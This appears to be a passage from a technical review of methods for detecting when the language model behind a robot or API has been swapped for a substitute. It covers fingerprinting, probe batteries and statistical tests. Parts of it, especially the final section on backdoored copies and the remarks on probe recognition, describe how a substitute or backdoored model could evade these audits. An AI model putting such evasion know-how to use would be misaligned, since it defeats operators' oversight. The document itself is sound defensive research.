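Their existing data would be a good place to start. Four models each attempted 40 tasks ten times, which should give about 1,600 logged runs. A researcher could delete the model names from the logs, train a classifier to identify the model on some of the tasks, and test it on the others, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

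Four models are too few to test open-set identification properly, so a new experiment might use eight. These should include some closely related models, such as two versions from one company. If each model did all 40 tasks once a day for ten days, there would be 3,200 runs. At a minute per run, including returning the robot to its starting position, the experiment would take a little over five hours a day.

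**Splitting by task and day.** The classifier would train on 32 tasks from the first seven days. The other runs would form three separate tests:

| Tasks | Days | Runs | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 training tasks | First seven | 1,792 | (used for training) |
| 8 new tasks | First seven | 448 | The fingerprint depends on the task |
| 32 training tasks | Last three | 768 | The fingerprint changes over time |
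| 8 new tasks | Last three | 192 | The method wouldn't work in ordinary use |

Repeating this five times, with a different group of eight tasks each time, would let every task serve once as a new one. Each group should contain four structured tasks, two open-ended tasks and two safety tasks, to match the mix in the full set. Repeated runs of the same task resemble each other, so the researcher should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks rather than individual runs.

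*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends setting test data aside early and accounting for when it was collected. This matters for hosted models because their speed can vary and providers may change the models during an experiment. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that a hosted model's speed varied between providers and over time, and that demand followed a daily cycle with a peak in the afternoon. Several of them work for the company whose service supplied the data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes.

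Researchers who identify radio transmitters from small quirks in their signals face the same problem. In *WiSig* (2021), accuracy was above 99% on signals captured on the same day as the training data, but lower on signals captured a few weeks later. *The Day-After-Tomorrow* (2023) found that switching a radio off and on again could reduce accuracy even within one day. The robot and its harness should therefore restart between sessions.

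The day on which a model runs may affect its choices less than its timing. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a hosted model repeatedly received identical requests to rank items, and its answers agreed almost as closely across days (0.800) as within a day (0.805).

All eight models should run every day, in random order. If model A ran on Monday and model B on Tuesday, the classifier could learn to recognise a slow server or a worn battery.

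The researcher should train one classifier on timing, one on actions and one on both. In the ROSClaw experiments, the four models' average response times ranged only from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of models doing financial tasks, average response time rose from 1.35 to 6.13 seconds as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 16. A busy server could therefore completely hide the timing differences between models, so the score of the classifier trained only on actions would be the most important result.

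One robot task may be too short to identify a model. The browser classifier needed about 100 events to approach its best score, while a ROSClaw task takes 6 to 15 turns. The comparison is rough because one browser action can produce several events, but it suggests testing the classifier on groups of five, ten and twenty tasks as well as on single tasks.

The researcher would hold out each of the eight models in turn as the unenrolled one, leaving all its runs out of the training data. The alarm threshold should be set using only the other seven, since an operator would have no examples of an unknown substitute. The results should give a separate AUROC for each held-out model, because an average could hide an outlier like Seed-2.0-Lite.

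Cardenas and colleagues tested two models on eight simple tasks and found that rewording the prompt changed completion rates by less than three percentage points. Rewording could still make a classifier less accurate at identifying the model, even if the robot completes just as many tasks, so some of the test runs should use a reworded prompt.

The researcher would then test the classifier on the four-legged and humanoid robots, using only tasks that suit all three bodies and expressing speeds as fractions of each robot's limit. Finally, they would repeat the experiment in ROSA, the second robot framework, first with a classifier trained only on ROSClaw runs and then with one trained on runs from both frameworks.

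If robots resemble browser agents, accuracy will probably fall close to chance in the new harness and mostly recover once the training data includes runs from that harness. An operator would then have to enrol every model again after a major change to the harness. Accuracy in a new body is harder to predict, because the tools and prompts would stay largely the same while the available movements changed.

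## Checking a model with set tasks

A delivery robot mostly faces situations with one sensible next step, so two good models will usually do the same thing. Suppose two models differ only in how they respond to a failed sensor reading, which happens on one delivery in 50. An operator would need to watch about 50 deliveries to see the difference once, but could see it in every run by making a reading fail on purpose. Set tasks also give every model the same instruction from the same starting point, so less of the variation in behaviour comes from differences between jobs.

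The effect of task choice is clearest for text models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) analysed the effect of slightly altering a model that nearly always picks its most likely token. The alteration is almost impossible to detect when one token is clearly ahead, because the answer stays the same, but even a tiny alteration can break a tie between two tokens.

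The researchers found such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. On nine small models, collecting three answers to each of five such prompts detected alterations with an AUROC of 0.90. Checking a model every hour this way would cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only the model's outputs reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

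A prompt that produces a tie in one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce a tie in a different model, so an operator would probably need to search for new prompts after every approved update.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared reading a model's replies with sending it probes in chat conversations where a cheaper model took over halfway through. A classifier that only read the replies detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in place of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in 72% after a takeover, because DeepSeek imitated the style of the earlier replies. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which is more closely related to Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Probes such as "flip a coin" detected every substitute, before and after the takeover.

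However, the probes raised false alarms in long conversations. With thresholds based on fresh conversations, they flagged the real Sonnet 28% of the time and the real Gemma-3-27B every time. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. A robot's model may also behave differently after running for a long time, so an operator should start each probe in a new session.

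### LIDAR's three pairs of tasks

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* introduced LIDAR in September 2026 as a method for identifying the language models behind coding agents. It is unrelated to the laser sensors of the same name, and is probably the closest existing precedent for a robot test. The auditor runs the agent's harness on their own computer, connects it to the service they want to check, and gives it three pairs of small programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair ask for the same result but differ in one condition.

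| Pair | Task | Plain version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt tells the model to run the tests and report the result |
| Recover | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error, marked as safe to retry |
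| Resolve | Trim usernames and make them lower case, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instruction | One test requires the program to keep capital letters |

These tasks are easy, and different models may well write the same code, but they can still take different steps. In one set of runs of the plain Verify task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked for other places that used the function, and ran the tests.

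Every run starts in a new session with a fresh copy of the files. The six runs together make one sample. LIDAR keeps the results of both versions instead of subtracting one from the other, because a model that always tests its work and a model that never does would both show a difference of zero.

### From six runs to a name

LIDAR turns the six runs into a verdict as follows:

1. The auditor's computer records the messages, tool calls, test results and file changes. A dishonest service can alter what it sends, but the method assumes that it can't alter these local records.
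2. A program translates each harness's records into common actions, such as inspecting a file, editing it or running a test.
3. The program computes 272 features. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular version of a task, such as whether the model retried a failed test before looking for the cause. The other 128 are averages and spreads across the six runs. Response times and model names are left out.
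4. For each enrolled model in each harness, the auditor collects 15 reference samples and fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a distribution made by adding several bell curves together. Each reference sample supplies one curve.
5. The program scores a new sample against every enrolled model and picks the model with the highest score.
6. A separate detector checks whether the match is good enough. If it falls below a threshold, the answer is "unknown".

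The score for a model with *n* reference samples is

s = log[(1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2t)]

where *dᵢ* is the distance from the new sample to the centre of curve *i*, and *t* sets how wide the curves are. The distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model. It also allows for features that tend to rise and fall together. To limit the effect of one odd run, LIDAR moves each curve's centre three-quarters of the way towards the model's average.

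For example, suppose the only feature is how many times a model runs the tests. Model A's reference samples have 2, 3 and 4 test runs, and model B's have 6, 7 and 8. With a within-model variance of 1 and *t* = 4, a new sample with 4 test runs scores −0.13 for A and −1.12 for B, so A is the better match.

A sample with 20 test runs would score −35.8 for A and −20.9 for B. B is again the better match, but 20 is so far from any of B's counts that the sample probably came from another model. The "unknown" detector is meant to catch such samples. The researchers train it on samples from enrolled models and from some models outside the list, and set its threshold on separate data.

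### How well LIDAR works

In three harnesses, the researchers tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. For the open-set test, they enrolled 16 of the models, used four others to develop the detector, and kept the last four as unknowns for the final test.

| Harness | Correctly named, all 24 enrolled | Correctly named and accepted, 16 enrolled | Unknown model wrongly accepted |
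|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

Random guessing among 24 models would be right about 4% of the time. The best of three rival methods, which compares the models' text responses, scored between 67% and 81%. The mini-swe-agent result is especially encouraging because the researchers chose LIDAR's features and settings using only the other two harnesses. They still had to collect new reference samples for mini-swe-agent, and they haven't tested LIDAR on a harness without reference samples.

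The open-set results are much weaker. When an enrolled model was running, LIDAR failed to confirm it in about a quarter of samples or slightly more, either by returning "unknown" or by identifying the wrong model. A stricter setup reduced wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR confirmed only 59% of samples from enrolled models. One six-run sample is therefore not enough to accuse a provider of substitution. The test also included only four unknown models, all from families LIDAR had already seen, so another four might give quite different rates.

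Enrolment is the most time-consuming step. Fifteen reference samples require 90 runs for each model in each harness, and the detector needs another 15 samples per model. The main closed-set experiment took 12,960 runs. An operator could use fewer reference samples, because nine gave an average accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 95.1% for fifteen. If each run on a robot took three minutes, including resetting the robot, 90 runs would take four and a half hours per model. Each later check would take six runs, or 18 minutes.

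Removing the Resolve pair lowered average accuracy the most, by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for Recover and 2.8 for Verify. So conflicting instructions might be a good basis for robot probes too. Using only the plain versions lowered accuracy to 87.9%, and using only the changed versions lowered it to 90.6%. But either change also halved the number of runs, so these results don't show how much the pairing itself helps.

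The researchers also tested two simple disguises on six GLM and Qwen models in two of the harnesses. A hidden instruction to conceal the model's identity left accuracy at 100% on OpenCode and lowered it from 97.2% to 91.7% on mini-swe-agent. Rewriting the model's final message had no effect. This is unsurprising because the tool calls stayed the same.

The LIDAR experiments didn't include a substitute that imitates the approved model's working habits, or a service that sends only the probes to the approved model. Prompting a substitute to imitate those habits might be difficult, because LIDAR's evidence is spread over many of them. The most informative group of features typically supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence for a sample. However, fine-tuning could copy many habits at once.

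### Choices with no right answer

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used simpler probes that might be easier to adapt for robots. They gave models everyday jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would each do the job equally well. They shuffled the order of the tools, gave them descriptions of similar length, and recorded only which one the model called.

With 20 such jobs, repeated 50 times each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open models and all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. In these tests, it never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself. The 1,000 requests typically cost well under a dollar. Replacing the tools' names with random ones made no difference in a test on 12 models, so the method doesn't depend on familiar brand names.

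When requests were scarce, repeating jobs was more useful than adding new ones. With 100 requests, ten jobs repeated ten times distinguished 92% of the pairs, compared with 66% for twenty jobs repeated five times. With five repeats, an auditor can't tell a model that picks one tool 80% of the time from one that picks it 60% of the time.

A robot's harness could offer the same kind of choice. To reach a point two metres away, for example, a model could send velocity commands itself or give the destination to the navigation software. Both would be safe, and the log would record which one the model chose.

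Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's choices on 48 jobs. The copy passed the test on those jobs but failed on 12 others it had not trained on. An auditor should therefore keep some probes private and replace them from time to time.

### The battery that two models answered identically

The technical report *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less successful test of whether probes could reveal a substituted model. The test used 24 multiple-choice questions on spatial understanding, what objects can be used for, task planning, when to refuse, and pairs of similar actions of which only one is allowed.

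In July 2026 the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and to Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's Antigravity, without using a robot. Each model answered all the questions three times, and its fingerprint was the list of letters it chose.

All 144 answers were A. The responsible option was always A, so that a simple program could score the answers. When the researchers then added a preamble pressing the models to be efficient, neither model changed any answers. This test would not have detected the change if someone had replaced one model with the other.

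Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the models matched because both answered correctly. The right answer was also always A, so a model that always picked the first option would have matched too. The battery recorded only final answers, whereas LIDAR would have recorded what the models did to reach them. The result is good evidence that this battery can't tell these two models apart, but weak evidence about behavioural testing in general.

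### The coverage bound

Qin and colleagues call their broader conclusion the coverage bound: "a fixed probe set certifies only the surface it probes." A substitute that responds to every probe as the approved model would will pass, whatever it does on other tasks. Passing can show that the model behaves acceptably on the probed tasks, but not that it is the approved model. They would therefore use signed commitments to establish identity, and probes only to warn that something may have changed.

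The evidence supports the view that ambiguous tasks identify a model better than questions with one right answer, which do so poorly. For example, Cardenas and colleagues saw four different responses to "Shake and bake".

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by asking text models factual questions. On easy questions, other models matched the reference model's answer 78% to 96% of the time. On questions near the edge of the reference model's knowledge, they matched it only 44% to 79% of the time, while the reference model repeated its own answer 84% to 93% of the time. Wrong answers were also useful if the model gave them consistently.

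Questions can also be too hard. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. A robot instruction could similarly be too vague if the approved model interprets it differently in every run.

Qin and colleagues accept that a richer battery might separate GPT-5.5 from Gemini. The bound would still hold, because any fixed set of probes leaves some behaviour unexamined. For example, the Qwen copy passed on 48 familiar jobs but failed on 12 new ones. A backdoored copy of the approved model could pass any number of ambiguous tasks if none contained the trigger. Better probes reduce the number of substitutes that would pass, but can't reduce it to zero.

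An ambiguous probe may help to tell two models apart without showing which is safer, as when one model passes a box on the left and the other passes it on the right. An operator who wants to check both identity and safety will probably need separate tasks for each.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a substitute agrees with the approved model on each probe with probability 0.95, and the probes are independent. It will agree on all 24 probes, and the operator will miss the substitution, with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. With 90 probes, that probability falls to 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.01.

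The number needed depends heavily on how often the two models agree:

| Chance of agreeing on each probe | Chance of agreeing on all 24 | Probes needed to reduce the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.005 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 459 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | No number is enough |

Twenty-one probes with 80% agreement are about as good as 90 with 95% agreement, so choosing better probes can be more efficient than adding more. The last row repeats the coverage bound.

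These figures assume that the approved model always repeats its answers. If it repeats each one with probability 0.99, it will match its own record on all 90 probes only 40% of the time, so demanding a perfect match would usually raise a false alarm. Fang and colleagues avoid this by measuring how often the approved model disagrees with itself, then checking whether the service disagrees with it significantly more often. In their main experiment, this method caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services.

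The probes also need to be independent. If the 90 probes are only 24 questions in several wordings, and each model gives the same answer to every wording of a question, the chance of missing the substitute is still 0.29.

Finally, the provider must not know the probes in advance, and probes for a robot should look like ordinary tasks. A provider that recognises a probe can send it to the approved model and use the substitute for everything else. Tian found that a simple text classifier recognised 98% of probes of several common kinds and mistook 1% of ordinary requests for probes. It recognised none of the factual questions modelled on those of Fang and colleagues until it had seen an example, and 40% after seeing one.

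### Illustration: a ground robot with a failed reading

This probe and the drone probe after it are illustrations, not tested methods. This one borrows the idea of LIDAR's Recover pair.

A small wheeled robot starts in a taped-off area that is empty except for a cardboard box two metres in front of it. Its top speed is 0.2 metres per second, and a person stands by with a stop button. The instruction is "Check that the way is clear, then move a bit closer to the box."

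In the plain version, everything works. In the changed version, the harness answers the model's first request for a laser scan with a temporary error, marked as safe to retry, and later requests work normally. Only the error message is false. A separate controller still receives the real scans and stops the robot half a metre from any obstacle, so the robot is safe even if the model drives it without a scan.

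The operator would record:

- which sensor the model reads first, and how many readings it takes before moving
- whether it retries after the error, switches to the camera, moves anyway or asks for help
- whether it sends velocities or a navigation goal
- how far "a bit closer" is, and what speed it requests
- whether it checks the robot's position afterwards

If the model never requests a laser scan, it never encounters the error. The operator should record this as a separate outcome, because it doesn't show how the model handles errors.

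### Illustration: a drone with two heights

A small drone flies inside a netted indoor area, with a geofence at 4 metres. The instruction is "Read the inspection file, look at the marker from all sides at a height of 2 metres, then land." The file also gives the height as 2 metres in the plain version of the task, but gives it as 3 metres in the changed version.

The model has to handle a conflict, as in LIDAR's Resolve pair. Both heights are safe, so the operator can let the model choose. The operator would record the height the model requests and whether it mentions the conflict or asks about it. The route may be just as useful, since "from all sides" doesn't specify the direction, the number of stops or whether the drone turns to face the marker. The operator could also use the log to count how often the model checks its position.

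### Expected noise

Several things besides the model could affect the results of both probes.

| Source of noise | What it could change | How to reduce its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random sampling | Any of its choices | Repeat each version at least ten times |
| A busy server | Response times | Leave timing out of the main comparison |
| Wheel slip, air currents or a weak battery | The path the machine follows | Compare requested actions, not measured movement |
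| Different sensor readings | What the model responds to | Use the same starting point and lighting, and save the readings |
| A new prompt, harness or autopilot | Almost everything | Collect new reference runs |

Testing a model ten times on each version of both probes, in random order, would take 40 runs, or about two hours at three minutes per run.

Testing the drone in simulation would be cheaper and safer. If simulation is used, it should be used for both the reference runs and the later checks, because a model may behave differently when told that the aircraft is real, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

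The operator could vary the objects, distances and wording to keep the probes private. Each new version would need its own reference runs, so the operator could sensibly prepare several while they can still be confident that the approved model is running.

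## Deciding whether a deployed model has been replaced

An operator who suspects substitution needs to decide whether the approved model produced the recent behaviour under permitted conditions. The operator doesn't usually need to identify the model now in control. The *null hypothesis*, the explanation kept by default, is that the approved model is still running.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, wrote out the problem for text services. If P(y | x) is the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x*, the two hypotheses are:

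- Null: P(y | x) is the same for the deployed model and the approved one, for every prompt
- Alternative: P(y | x) differs for at least one prompt

This is stricter than most robot operators would want. Changing the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are) makes the null hypothesis false even if nobody has replaced the model. *API-TAIL* therefore uses a *composite* null hypothesis. The auditor lists the legitimate ways of running the model, and the provider counts as honest if any of them could explain the replies.

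For a robot, the list might cover the harness version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the longest session the operator allows. The operator should write this list down before testing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an alarm was correct.

### Comparing two samples

One approach is to collect traces while the operator still trusts the model, and compare them with recent ones. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, measures how far apart the two samples are. It uses a *kernel*, a function *k* that gives a higher score to two traces the more alike they are:

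MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here *a* and *a′* are traces from the approved model, *b* and *b′* are recent traces, and E is the average over pairs. If one model produced both samples, two traces from different samples are about as alike as two from the same sample, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose a model can move a robot to a point by sending either velocities or a destination, and the kernel is 1 when two traces contain the same type of command and 0 otherwise. Destinations appear in 80% of the approved model's traces and 60% of the recent ones. Two approved traces match with probability 0.68, two recent traces with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

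A *permutation test* shows whether an MMD² of 0.08 could easily arise by chance. The operator pools all the traces, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². With 50 traces in each sample, about 5% of these splits would give a value of at least 0.08, which is weak evidence of a change. With 100 traces in each sample and the same percentages, about 0.3% would.

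The choice of kernel determines which changes the test can detect. For text, Cai and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions where two replies have the same token. Wang and colleagues offered the model several equivalent tools and compared only which one it called. This made their test less sensitive than text-based tests to harmless changes in how a provider runs the model. Comparing tool calls would probably work better for robots too, but the method still needs reference data from a source the operator trusts.

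### Testing one prompt at a time

A *sequential likelihood-ratio test* can reduce the number of prompts needed by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. The test needs a specific alternative to the approved model. For example, the approved model might be GPT-5.2 and the suspected substitute Llama 4 Maverick. Cardenas and colleagues measured out-of-policy rates of 9% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Llama 4 Maverick on the wheeled robot.

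After each prompt, the operator adds this amount to a running total, using natural logarithms:

log [P(result | substitute) / P(result | approved model)]

A prompt with a blocked request adds log(0.43/0.09), or 1.56, to the total, and a prompt without one adds log(0.57/0.91), or −0.47. For error rates of 1% in each direction, the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and concludes that the approved model is still running when it reaches −4.6. Three prompts in a row with blocked requests would be enough for an alarm, and ten in a row without any would end the test with no alarm.

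The average number of prompts the test needs is roughly the threshold divided by the average step. With Llama 4 in control, the average step is 0.43 × 1.56 − 0.57 × 0.47, or about 0.41, so the test takes about 11 prompts. If the substitute is Claude Opus 4.6, with a rate of 14%, the average step is only 0.013.

| Comparison | Average prompts if the model has been replaced | Average prompts if it hasn't |
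|---|---|---|
| 9% against 43% | 11 | 16 |
| 9% against 14% | 340 | 390 |

At one minute per prompt, detecting Llama 4 would take 11 minutes and detecting Claude nearly six hours. A test with a fixed number of prompts and the same error rates would need about 870 prompts to distinguish 9% from 14%.

These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent and the operator knows the approved model's rate exactly. Neither condition holds for the published data, which come from ten tasks repeated ten times. The 95% interval for the 9% rate runs from 4.7% to 16.4%, so the true rate could be 14%, and the second test would then nearly always flag the approved model as a substitute. Measuring a 9% rate to within one percentage point would take about 3,100 independent prompts, so blocked requests alone are not a practical way to distinguish GPT-5.2 from Claude.

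Detection is harder still when the operator permits a wide range of conditions. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 9% to 22% across two harnesses and two versions of the prompt. If the operator permits all of these and doesn't record which one is in use, Claude's 14% falls inside the permitted range, and no number of prompts would reveal that Claude had replaced GPT-5.2. The test could still detect Llama 4, but it would have to compare 22% with 43%, which takes about 41 prompts instead of 11. This is another reason to keep separate references for each harness and prompt.

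The operator also has to choose the alternative hypothesis without knowing what the substitute is. A test for a rise to 43% would miss a substitute that breaks the limits less often than the approved model, so the operator would need a second test to detect a fall.

Finally, a replacement can happen in the middle of a test. If the running total has already fallen to −4, the substitute's first few blocked requests would only bring it back towards zero. A common remedy, called CUSUM, is to reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative and watch only for the alarm threshold. The operator then has to set that threshold according to how often false alarms are acceptable, because a test that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

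### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 robots every day with a test that has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 95% of replacements. On a day when one robot's model has been replaced, the operator should expect:

- 0.95 true alarms from the replaced model
- 9.99 false alarms from the other 999 robots

That is about 11 alarms, of which only about 9% are true. On a day with no replacements, there would still be about ten. Even an operator who checked a single robot daily would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

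If the robots shared a cloud model and the provider replaced it for everyone, about 950 robots would raise an alarm on the same day instead of the usual ten. An operator with a large fleet could therefore detect the change quite easily by counting alarms, even with a mediocre test. An attack on one robot's network connection would still be hard to distinguish from the daily false alarms.

### What audits of text services have found

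Researchers have tested methods of detecting substitution mostly on text services. A switch to an unrelated model is fairly easy to detect, but it is much harder to detect a *quantised* copy, in which the provider has rounded the model's weights to save memory.

Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, using 10,000 training replies from each version. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. In an earlier study, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger and smaller models from one series apart.

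General ability tests were little better at detecting a replaced model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. The MMD test detected quantised copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, and it sometimes showed large differences between two genuine deployments of the same model.

Checking for identical replies also failed. Cai and colleagues set two open models to always choose the most likely token, then compared replies from commercial services with those from their own copies on 100 prompts. The replies never matched.

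A replaced model is much easier to detect if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor use the same *seed*, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor can then regenerate each reply with a trusted copy of the model and compare the two versions token by token. With 300 tokens of output, this method distinguished a model from a copy rounded to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999). A robot might produce that much output in a few minutes of tool calls, but the operator would need a copy of the model, which closed providers don't supply.

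*One Token Is Enough*, published in July 2026, tested a very cheap method that needs no such cooperation. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or city, in four languages, and put each question to most models 30 times. The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer 47.

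The method checks a model's claimed identity by comparing its answers with stored ones, and accepts the claim if the difference is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, it rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight question-and-language combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%.

These rates are good for a test that uses so few resources, but too high to rely on the test alone for a large fleet. Testing 1,000 robots daily with a 7.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 73 false alarms a day. The study also excluded models that always reason before answering, and many robots may use such models. The test could still be a useful first check, since the harness can send the questions while the robot is parked.

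### When only some requests go to the substitute

Averages are harder to use when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. If Llama 4 handled 10% of a robot's safety prompts and GPT-5.2 handled the rest, the out-of-policy rate would rise from 9% to only 12.4%, and the sequential test would need about 700 prompts instead of 11.

Cai and colleagues saw the same problem in text. When 20% of the replies came from a quantised copy of the model, the MMD test flagged the service hardly more often than it would have flagged one that used only the original model.

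*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, looks for individual odd replies instead of a shift in the average. The auditor needs a local copy of the approved model and does the following:

1. For each token in a reply, calculate how surprising it is to the approved model, *s*, from the probability that the model gives it.
2. Subtract *H*, the average surprise at that point if the model had written the reply. Add up the differences over the whole reply and divide by their expected spread: z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). A typical reply scores near zero.
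3. Find the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which tend to shift every reply in the same direction.
4. Count the replies that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

The researchers ran the approved model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the limit so that false alarms stayed at or below 5% in every one. The limit was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

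The table gives the chance of detection from 200 ordinary chat replies.

| Approved model | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% |
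| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a close relative | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The method easily detected unrelated models, including at low rates, but it almost completely missed one deployment of the previous version, even with 400 replies. This matters for robots because quietly continuing to use an older version is one of the more likely kinds of substitution by a provider.

The highest false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. The researchers also adapted an MMD test and a rank-based test to allow for the same legitimate configurations. Neither test detected any 10% substitutions among short replies.

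A robot that takes 6 to 15 turns per task would produce 200 replies in 13 to 33 tasks. But its tool calls are much shorter than chat replies, which probably makes detection harder. When the researchers limited replies to 30 tokens, the chance of detecting 10% replacement by the previous version, from the other provider, fell from 69% to 33%. Tool calls also follow a fixed format, so many of their tokens would reveal little about which model wrote them.

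### How honest changes cause false alarms

In the same study, the developer of Qwen3.8 applied a penalty that discourages repetition. When the researchers left such penalties out of their list of legitimate configurations, they flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies. Including the penalties lowered this to 3.5%. Another provider openly added its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. Those were false alarms only if the customer had agreed to the added prompt.

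Switching providers can have a similar effect. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that each claimed to run the same model. In ten pairs, the two services differed more from each other than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Some services may have substituted a model, but Bruckner notes that updated weights, agreed quantisation or caching could also explain the differences. GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through Microsoft's Azure than through OpenAI directly.

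Long conversations can distort the results of an MMD test, as well as those of the probes described earlier. Tian reported in November 2026 that the test rejected all nine honest models, in 55% to 100% of repetitions depending on the model, when they were continuing long conversations and the reference samples came from new conversations. The test could also wrongly reject the model in a robot halfway through a shift if the references came from a freshly started robot.

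Tian's remedy, LINEUP, gives the official model the same conversation history as the suspect model. At each turn in the audit, the auditor sends that history to the official model four times, then ranks the suspect reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of the official model. A reply from the official model would rank last one time in five by chance, so a single last place is weak evidence of a replacement. Four last places in a row would occur by chance in only about one in 600 audits.

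Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using four turns each. It detected 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. The 16 extra calls cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. In tests on open models with eight turns, LINEUP also detected partial replacement in about 78% of cases where the substitute wrote half the replies, but only about 35% where it wrote a quarter.

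An operator could probably adapt this for a robot. The harness would save everything the model had received before a decision, send it to a trusted deployment several times, and compare the tool calls. The robot wouldn't carry out the extra calls, so the check would be safe even during a delivery. However, Tian tested chat, and in a small trial with an agent-style prompt and a list of tools, only 1% of replies requested a tool.

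The references also have to be collected close to the time of the replies. When Tian collected them two to four days later, the method wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Tian advises collecting them within the same minute if possible, and repeating the whole audit if the provider releases an update partway through.

The way the auditor scores replies affects which honest changes raise an alarm. When Tian's method used a classifier trained to recognise models, it flagged at most 14% of honest sessions after changes such as a new temperature, an added prompt or mild quantisation. When it used the approved model's exact probabilities, it flagged every session after a change of temperature. The classifier suits an operator who only wants to know which model is running, and the exact score suits a contract that also fixes the settings.

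### Hostile substitutes

The tests so far assume that nobody has designed the substitute to pass them. A backdoored copy of the approved model breaks that assumption.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested whether replay could detect such copies. Zhou trained three backdoors into each of three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). One responded to a keyword, one to the meaning of the prompt, and one to a combination of conditions. Zhou then gave the original and altered models the same prompts at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next token, and compared their replies character by character.

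Replay detected the altered copies 99.1% of the time with ten prompts per test, 100% with 25, and 99.1% with 200. Across 357 combinations of model, backdoor, prompts and test size, the lowest detection rate was 90%.

These results are encouraging, but the backdoors seem to have been unusually easy to detect. The altered copies' replies had an average similarity to the originals' of only 0.057, where 1 means identical text. In another of Zhou's experiments, replies from different companies' models averaged 0.114. The training had evidently changed the copies' ordinary replies a great deal, which a careful attacker would try to avoid. Zhou leaves open whether replay would detect stealthier copies.

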